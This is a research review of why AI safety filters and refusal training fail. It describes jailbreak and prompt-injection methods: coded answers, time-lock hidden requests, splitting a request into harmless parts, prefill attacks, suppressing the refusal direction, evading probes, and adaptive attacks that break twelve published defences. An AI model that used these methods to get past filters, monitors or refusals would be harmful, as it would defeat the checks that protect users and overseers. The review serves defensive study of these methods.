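Computer programs are the hardest texts to sort as harmful or harmless. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The usual proof uses the halting problem. For any program Q, one can write a new program that simulates Q until it finishes and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when Q finishes. A filter that never made a mistake could therefore tell whether any given program finishes,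 and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

The theorem shows that every filter misjudges some program, but it doesn't show an attacker how to find a program that a particular filter misjudges. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. And a filter can avoid passing harmful programs by blocking every program it can't verify as safe, although this would be very frustrating for programmers.

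Glukhov and colleagues' other proof does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code, that the user may know how to decode it, and that the filter sees only the final answer. They require the filter to forbid every encoded version of a forbidden text, since the user can recover the original. If a filter permits some texts and forbids others, a reversible code can swap any permitted text with a forbidden one. The permitted text might then be the forbidden one in disguise, so the filter has to forbid it too. A consistent filter must therefore permit every text or forbid every text.

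An attacker can do this in practice because the user chooses the code. The main requirement is a model good enough to apply the code without errors, which was an obstacle in 2023 but is a much smaller one now. However, the user has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that checks the request as well as the answer has access to that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues say the proof doesn't cover such filters, and they leave aside filters that read the model's internal states. OpenAI's Astra has classifiers that screen whole conversations and others that read internal activity, so the proof is mainly a warning against relying on a filter that checks answers in isolation.

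Screening whole conversations doesn't help if the forbidden answer never appears in any one of them. An attacker can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and put them together afterwards, so the filter fails even if it classifies every part correctly. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text *w* as S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the *e*'s are permitted parts and S is the structure that combines them. In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough, because one can stand for 0 and the other for 1, and the model can spell out any text one bit at a time. At eight bits a character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, so anybody monitoring the account ought to notice.

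Using a few meaningful parts takes far less effort, but the attacker then has to know S. Similarly, someone can assemble a document from permitted letters only if they already know what it says. Experts therefore seem to gain more from this method than the novices in the companies' frameworks. But an AI model can supply some of the missing structure. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) found that a small model got more hazardous knowledge from a larger, filtered model by asking harmless-looking questions than by using a standard jailbreaking method. The questioning typically took about six exchanges.

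Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use access controls and user monitoring. These measures limit who can ask and how much, so they again rely on assumptions about how many accounts an attacker has and how patient the attacker is, which a perfect filter would not need.

### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

In the coded-answer attack, the user and the model share a code that the filter doesn't have. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no shared code. This attack relies on the filter having much less computing power than the model it guards, as most filters do. (An earlier version of the paper was released in 2025 as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.)

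The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known version, from 1996, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers *p* and *q* to get *n*, then picks a number *r*. The solver starts with *r* and squares *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. The maker can use *p* and *q* to take a shortcut. With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver has to square ten times to get 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long and *t* is huge, cryptographers know of no shortcut for anyone who lacks *p* and *q*.

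Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, and process the result so that it looks like random bits. They then give these bits to a program that writes ordinary, harmless prompts and uses random bits to choose its words. The resulting prompt reads like any other. A suitably built model can recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. A filter that could tell these prompts from harmless ones could also tell the puzzle from random bits, and by assumption no program can do that in the time the filter has. The filter must therefore either let the attack through or block harmless prompts just as often.

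Making such a prompt takes the attacker very little effort, but the model has to be built to unpack it. The theorem states that every model has a modified version that is open to this attack. This doesn't mean that any given deployed model is already open to jailbreaks, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that co-author Greg Gluch gave at MIT. The result is most relevant to a regulator who has to police a model that somebody else built, and Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals.

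In a test on existing filters, disguising 1,097 known jailbreak prompts with simple encodings raised the share that got past Llama Guard 2, a filter with eight billion parameters, from 34% to between 66% and 88%. So real filters do miss prompts that a stronger model can decode. But the filter was small, the attack did not adapt to it, and a prompt that gets past a filter must still get the model to comply.

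Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability, which goes well beyond what the theorem shows. If the model runs for *t* steps, the theorem rules out filters that run for fewer than about *t* to the power ε, a constant between 0 and 1. If ε is a half and the model takes a trillion steps, the theorem covers filters that take less than a million. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power, which is generous by current standards, could take 100 billion steps, far more than the theorem covers.

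An output filter can also catch a hidden request from its answer, since the modified model answers in plain text. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail too, even if they run for longer than the model, but only where harm is itself extremely hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harmful answers are easy to recognise. Instructions for a known weapon are presumably fairly easy to recognise.

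*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another, even narrower impossibility result. It covers only defences that adjust prompts continuously, so that similar prompts stay similar, while keeping the model useful. It does not cover safety training, filters with a sharp cut-off, combinations of defences or human review, which make up most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use.

### Guarantees that do hold

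A few of the positive results place no limit on the attacker's computing power. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm that combines several models, of which *s* are safe, without needing to know which ones. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the answer's probability under each model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections in a row, it returns nothing.

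In any one round, the chance of returning a particular answer equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities for it, which is at most the average for the safe models. With at most R rounds, the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the *s* safest models. This bound holds for every prompt and every definition of harm. For example, suppose there are three models, the two safest each give a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 times, and R is 10. The combined risk is then at most one in 1,000.

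The algorithm helps less against jailbreaks, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. If a universal jailbreak works half the time on all three models, the bound is ten times 50%, which exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The algorithm will also mostly return nothing unless the models give similar probabilities to the same answers, and even harmless language models may overlap very little. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes the original as not robust or practical enough for deployment and proposes identifying unsafe models and leaving them out.

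Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 guarantee for classifiers that may decline to answer. The defence abstains if it finds two rules that agree on all the training examples but disagree about the new input. Otherwise every rule that fits the examples, including the true one, gives the same answer, so that answer is right no matter who wrote the input. The guarantee requires the true rule to belong to a known class, and the number of examples needed grows with the complexity of that class. Nobody has a simple class that contains the true rule for separating harmful from harmless requests.

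Other guarantees apply only to attackers who don't adapt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, but an attacker can write another. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of AI judges on a fixed mix of inputs. The mix can include jailbreak attempts, and the paper gives a meaningful bound for one dataset of such attempts. The guarantee no longer holds once the mix changes, as it does when an attacker adapts.

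A guarantee can also rest on an assumption about the form of the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers, came with a proof that assumed jailbreaks stop working once *k* characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because success falls gradually as more characters change, and substitutes a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. An attack that works through its meaning may well still succeed after a few characters change, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six defences, questions whether the assumptions behind those defences apply to such attacks.

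*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* gives the guarantee closest to how companies actually limit attackers. Glukhov and colleagues measure how much forbidden information an attacker gains from all the answers together, rather than classing each answer as harmful or harmless. Their mechanism sometimes returns an empty answer, and does so more often when the possible leak is larger. This bounds the total leak to an attacker with a limited number of queries. They also prove that any such mechanism makes the model less useful to honest users. The bound holds only if the limit on queries is enforced, and an attacker with ten accounts may be able to exceed that limit tenfold.

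### Expensive is enough in cryptography

The obvious reply to the impossibility results is that security has never required attacks to be impossible. Anyone with unlimited computing power could break most of the encryption in everyday use by trying every key. *Governable AI* (2025) gives the example of a 256-bit key, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Trying them all at a billion billion guesses a second would take more than 10⁵¹ years, so the existence of this attack doesn't matter in practice.

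None of the three impossibility results shows that jailbreaking a well-defended commercial model takes little computation. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of a prompt, not the computation needed to find it, and their theorem is compatible with either a hopeless search or a quick one. An attacker guessing blindly at a 60-word passage from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10²⁴⁰ passages to try, far more than the number of possible 256-bit keys. An attacker with a good substitute for the bad component could sample a working prompt in seconds.

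Cryptographers have a reason to believe in the high figure that developers of refusal training lack. Adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no effort and doubles the work of trying every key. In Wolf and colleagues' model, by contrast, the defender gains little from halving α, which adds only 0.69/β sentences to the prompt, or about a seventh of a sentence when β is 5. More safety training may increase the work of searching by much more than that, but nobody has proved that it does.

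Cryptographers also use reductions, which are proofs that anyone who could break a system quickly could also solve some well-studied problem quickly, such as factoring the product of two large primes. This lets them state the attacker's budget in a robustness claim as a number of computing steps, and justify that number. *Governable AI* says that even an infinitely intelligent AI would have to try every key, but that holds only if the underlying assumption is true. For example, Ball and colleagues point out that quantum computers would break most proposed time-lock puzzles.

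In principle, a machine-learning defence can be secure against attackers with limited computing power even if unlimited attackers can break it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) gives a learning task where unlimited attackers can fool the classifier, but attackers with realistic computing power can't unless they break standard cryptographic assumptions. Computational limits can also hinder the defender. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar and Nakkiran, 2019) describes tasks where a robust classifier exists but no efficient one does. Both papers are about classification tasks, and neither shows that jailbreaking a chatbot is as hard as factoring large numbers.

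The methods researchers use to study such weaknesses seem to work but lack proofs. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan compares these methods to the cryptography of the 1950s and 1960s.

No one has proved that factoring is hard either. Mathematicians believe it is because many able people have failed to find a fast method, and red-teamers' failures to break a model are similar evidence that the model is robust. But every failed attempt at factoring since the 1970s counts as evidence about the same public problem. Each new model has different weights and usually different safeguards, so a month of failed attacks on one version is much weaker evidence about the next.

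## What refusal training changes inside a model

When an attack fails, testers usually don't learn why the model withstood it, so they can't tell whether a slightly different attack would have worked. Researchers have looked for the reason by examining what refusal training changes inside a model. This requires access to the weights, so most use open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their experiments can help explain why refusals fail on unfamiliar inputs, but can't show what resources an attack on a full commercial system requires. That also depends on classifiers, account bans and how quickly the developer patches a jailbreak, which the experiments mostly leave out.

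### Why refusal might not generalise

Researchers still use two explanations of why safety training fails from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Competing objectives* arise because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very improbable continuation of the text. *Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model learns to understand text from a huge range of sources but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it.

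Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks, mostly built on these two ideas, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They had black-box access and used 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red-teaming. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude none. The best single attack raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. An attacker who could try 28 of the attacks on each request would have succeeded on all 32 with either model.

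Some of the comparisons support the explanations more directly. An attack that set following instructions against refusing worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced its key phrase with a neutral one. Requests encoded in a simple way worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read them. Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still worked.

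However, Wei and colleagues couldn't see the models' weights or training data, and they describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation". Their explanations are also so loose that almost any successful jailbreak can be made to fit one of them afterwards. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the causes of jailbreak vulnerabilities were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques the model resists individually.

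Wei and colleagues argued that larger models wouldn't solve either problem, because refusal training has to cover each new ability. That seems less certain for reasoning models such as o1, which can use a new ability, like reading a cipher, to spot a disguised request.

### The first few words of an answer

With open-weight models, researchers can compare a model before and after safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time.) On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

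The Llama model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, writers rarely apologize for declining to provide something and then provide it, so a model can appear safe even if training changes only how its answers begin.

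To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far the two versions of each model disagreed at each point in a harmful answer:

D = Σ P_trained(w) · log( P_trained(w) / P_base(w) )

The sum runs over every possible next token *w*, and D is zero when the two versions agree. Suppose the untrained model starts a refusal 10% of the time and the trained one 95% of the time. If we count only two options, "refusal" and "anything else", D is about 2.0. In both Llama and Gemma, D was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

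The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first probability. If something gets the model past the opening, the rest of the answer is then almost as probable as it was before training. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama gave harmful output for 42.1% of requests, and 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%. This *prefill attack* takes almost no computation, but the attacker must control the start of the answer. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, and Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed it at the time. Training that mainly affects the opening may also help explain why a little retraining of public weights can undo refusals.

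Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply them either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from. They therefore trained Llama on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. Prefill attacks then succeeded on 3% to 5% of requests. The improvement was smaller against GCG, an automated white-box attack that searches for text to add to a request. GCG's success rate on the 330 instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

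The order of training examples also seems to matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), on average across three models, a staged order suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation.

### The pull of the text so far

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) suggests why training affects the opening of an answer most, even when the examples contain whole refusals. *Autoregressive consistency* is a model's tendency to continue in the way the text has begun. In the paper's definition, for any small number ε there is a point in the answer after which the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε.

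If a model can already finish a refusal once it has been started, it learns little from the later tokens during refusal training. Suppose the untrained model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5% and a later token 99%. The training loss for each token is −log of its probability, which is 3.0 for the first token and 0.01 for the later one. Lyu and colleagues prove that, late in the answer, the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities is at most C√(2ε), where C limits how sensitive the model's raw scores are to its weights. When ε is tiny, training barely changes these later predictions.

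But ε isn't tiny in real models. Later in the answer, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token a probability of around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose but far from certain. That puts ε at around 0.5, where the theorem limits the gradient to C, which it can't exceed anyway. The theorem therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it operates in real models, so the experiments matter more.

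If the account is right, harmful text anywhere in an answer, even in the middle of a refusal, should make the rest more likely to be harmful. (Wolf and colleagues' proof relies on a similar effect, in which each sentence of bad behavior raises the odds of another.) Lyu and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal. The attacks succeeded on more than 75% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. Like prefilling, the attack requires control over the answer's text, so its success rate doesn't measure how often someone who can only type requests would succeed.

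Their repair trains the model to return to refusing partway through harmful text. For each example, it tries 32 positions and trains on the one where the model is most likely to continue the text. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of extra training. The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
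|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 points | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The repair helps most against the attack it was built for. It is no better than the older method against prefilling, and on Gemma-2-9B it was somewhat worse, letting through 14% to 29% of prefill attacks where the older method let through 7% to 23%. It also helped against attacks through the prompt. On 200 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%, and the success rates of three automated methods that rewrite requests from at most 7.5% to 1% or less.

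### Refusal that depends on one direction

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat a pattern in these numbers as a direction and measure how strongly the activations point along it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that each chat model they studied had one direction that was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppressing it left the models largely unable to refuse 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted such a direction from the newer Qwen3-8B.

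Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the test on four open-weight models. Suppressing the direction raised the success rate of 200 plainly worded harmful requests from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. Suppressing it takes white-box access, but the finding also matters for attackers who can only write prompts, because all six jailbreak methods they examined weakened the activations along this direction, by up to 83%.

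One experiment suggests that weakening the direction helps jailbreaks succeed, rather than being only a side effect of them. In a version of Gemma2-9B that already had extra refusal training, one jailbreak weakened the direction by 96.4% and succeeded on 82% of requests. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its answers cut the success rate to zero. Adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80%.

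Later work found that refusal has more parts than this. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that could produce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. But adding any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which the paper attributes to a shared core.

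Coalson and Hong argue that these extra directions don't protect current models, since suppressing one is enough to disable refusal. They call such models fail-open, meaning the models comply when part of the safeguard fails. To make a model fail-closed, they train it over ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that refusal currently depends on, suppress it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse anyway. The model therefore has to develop a new way of refusing each time.

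On Llama3-8B, this seems to have produced redundancy. Suppressing all ten directions raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, trained with only the newest direction suppressed in each round, the rate rose to 97%. However, Coalson and Hong can't fully explain how their model refuses, because the last five directions were barely active on harmful requests.

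The researchers tested the defence on five models against six jailbreak methods. Attacks succeeded on an average of 1.6% of requests, compared with about 28% for the original models. The best rival defence averaged 2.1%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the rival also refused more harmless requests. Three of the six methods optimised their prompts directly against each defended model, which is a harder test than replaying old jailbreaks. But the researchers mostly used default settings, and none of the methods tries to suppress all the pathways together, as an attacker who had read the paper might. The project took about 5,200 GPU-hours, four-fifths of them spent generating attacks.

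One jailbreak still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to the defended Gemma2-9B. Prefill attacks succeeded on more than 83% of requests to the defended Llama3-8B, so redundant pathways don't necessarily make refusal extend deeper into an answer. Coalson and Hong left out reasoning models, which may refuse in a different way.

### Harm that registers without a refusal

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request even when its activations distinguish it from a harmless one. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in the model's activations, and that the harmfulness signal can remain when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found a similar signal after a model had begun to comply.

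Chat models receive a conversation with markers that show whose turn it is, and refusal training usually teaches the model to refuse directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker again partway through answers and recorded the activations there. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on these activations, could tell harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy. Probes that used activations at the last token of the answer were consistently less accurate.

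They built two defences on this, neither of which changes the model's weights. One inserts the marker at intervals, lets the model write up to 20 tokens separately from the answer, and stops the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. The other runs the probe on the activations at the marker and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

In the hardest test on Gemma-2-9B, the researchers supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Across four sets of requests, the undefended model refused at most 1.3% of the time, and a version with Qi and colleagues' recovery training refused 47% to 61%. The marker alone raised the refusal rate to 79% to 94%, and the probe raised it to at least 99.7%. The probe also wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of answers to each of eight sets of harmless requests.

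500 tokens of harmful text are easy to recognise, which makes the probe's accuracy less surprising. A separate filter from IBM caught at least 96% of the same cases. The probe's main advantage is speed. It takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate filter can take nearly half a second on a very long answer. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In a DeepSeek model, the probe worked almost perfectly but inserting the marker produced fewer refusals, so the signal it detected did not reliably lead to refusal.

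Zhang and colleagues also tested GCG and three methods that rewrite requests. On Gemma, the probe cut their average success rate from over 50% of requests to 2%. These methods are designed only to make a model comply, whereas an adaptive attacker would also try to hide the harm from the probe. The same concern applies to the classifiers that read Astra's internal activity.

### Training a model against a probe

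Developers can also train a model until a probe stops detecting harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried this on Mistral 7B, which had no refusal training, and on a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals had been removed. The probe's score *z* is positive for harmful text, and training reduces the sum of max(0, 1 + *z*) and a penalty for changing how the model answers ordinary requests.

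Training against a fixed probe failed. The loss fell to zero while the models went on giving harmful answers. Suppose harmful answers score +2 and harmless ones −2. If training shifts every score down by 3, harmful answers score −1 and the loss is zero, but the model's behaviour needn't have changed. The activations shifted in roughly this way. Refitting the probe after every training step prevented this evasion and made harmful answers much less common. Newly fitted probes could still detect harm in the trained models about as well as before, so a developer could keep using probes to monitor them.

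However, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' responses to harmful requests. The models, especially Mistral, sometimes produced garbled text. They also often changed the subject, such as by answering a question about a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". These responses may deny an attacker useful help, but they would also confuse anyone whose harmless request triggered them.

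The researchers tested the models on 40 harmful requests with GCG and prefill attacks, allowing GCG 10¹⁷ computing operations per request. The Llama model trained against a set of 16 continually updated probes withstood both attacks better than the original Llama 3 8B, which had ordinary refusal training. Suppressing refusal directions raised the original Llama's average harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the probe-trained models' average scores by at most 0.07.

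None of this establishes that the models are secure, because the researchers didn't adapt either attack to the defence. The paper acknowledges this and cites earlier work in which attacks optimised against defences based on internal activity got past them.

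## Experiments that compare static attacks with adaptive ones

A defence that stops known attacks may only have learned to recognise those attacks. Researchers can check by testing it against static attacks and then adaptive ones. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) made an early case for testing language models this way in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They tailored simple attacks to each model and reached a 100% success rate, as judged by GPT-4, against models that included GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and every Claude model they tried.

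These attackers could do more than type requests. Against most models they used the probabilities that the model gave to its next tokens, and against Claude they used either prefilling or attacks developed on other models. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that "adaptivity is crucial", because each model had weaknesses that others lacked. For example, R2D2's developers had trained the model to withstand GCG, but a different kind of attack still worked. However, an adaptive attacker also makes many attempts, so we can't tell from a high success rate alone whether adaptation or persistence was responsible.

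### Twelve defences attacked again

Most later experiments concern *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. The user is usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Designers use similar defences against both kinds of attack, including extra instructions, training and filters. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bypassed all eight injection defences it tested, with success rates above 50%.

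Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested against a fixed list of attacks, or against a general-purpose automated attack that they hadn't tailored to the defence.

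All the new attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the system's responses, keeps the most promising inputs and uses them to write better ones. There are four versions:

- Gradient search uses the model's weights to choose which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, which makes five attempts per session and 32 sessions per test case.
- The search attack has one model rewrite earlier attempts while another scores the results, for up to 800 queries. (The abstract calls this random search, but a model guides it.)
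- People write attacks by hand.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues used the attack versions they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit the scoring without breaking the defence.

| Type of defence | What it does | Fixed or earlier attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | As low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
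| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | Screens text with a separate classifier | 0% to 28% | 71% for PIGuard, 90% to 94% for the others |
| Secret knowledge (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a hidden check on the model's behaviour | Near zero for Data Sentinel, 23% for MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

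The filtering figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON figures are for Llama 3.3 70B. The designers used different benchmarks, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

MELON's hidden check depends on the attacker not knowing about it. The search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% with it, so secrecy provided only a little protection. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker model's early attempts all failed, and it improved sharply only after a few had partly worked, so a tester who stopped before that point would have reported a strong defence.

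The comparison with undefended models is more informative than the headline figures. Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel bookings and workplace messages. The number of queries is the median across scenarios where the attack succeeded.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
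| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so even a useless defence would have scored perfectly against it on that model. PIGuard made attacks harder, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so part of its protection may come from blocking harmless text. The drop from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini is harder to interpret, because results varied a lot between runs and each scenario was run only once. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

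The study deliberately left out one family of defences. In a "plan-then-execute" system, the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction can't add a new action. The attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. Such systems can do fewer tasks, since many jobs require an agent to read something and then decide. Because the study omitted them, its result covers only defences in which a model has to recognise or resist an attack.

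*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting passwords, because a program can search for a known piece of text, but developers who want to stop a model from helping with a weapon have no such list of text to search for.

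Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are directly about refusing harmful requests. RPO adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on adversarial examples. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. In both cases, the attacker's score used the probabilities the model gave to a harmful answer, which users of a commercial assistant may not be able to see.

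### A contest with $20,000 in prizes

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner. All the challenges used prompt injection in AgentDojo. Participants submitted one injection at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They saw a pseudonym for each model and didn't know whether a defence was running.

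The participants beat every challenge, though most submissions failed. With MELON, for example, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six models. The success rate per attempt therefore makes the defences look far safer than the rate per challenge does, and it depends heavily on who is attacking. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard in place. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so differences in participants' skill and effort probably explain the gap.

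On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single automated run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack. In 2025, a good automated attacker was about as effective as one motivated person, but less effective than a large group. Models have improved a great deal since, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's trained attacker now finds more successful injections than human red-teamers do.

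### Adaptation or persistence

Other groups have found smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The defences included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which all did well against static attacks. Adaptive attacks on those three succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below most of the rates that Nasr and colleagues measured for them. The size of the gap therefore depends on the attacker and the underlying model as well as the defence.

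*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a layered defence that stopped 94% of static injections and 87% of adaptive ones. That would be a good result if it held up, but the designers tested the defence themselves, and the image-recognition studies showed that designers have a poor record of finding weaknesses in their own defences. Some of the attackers in the test also got no feedback on whether an attempt had worked.

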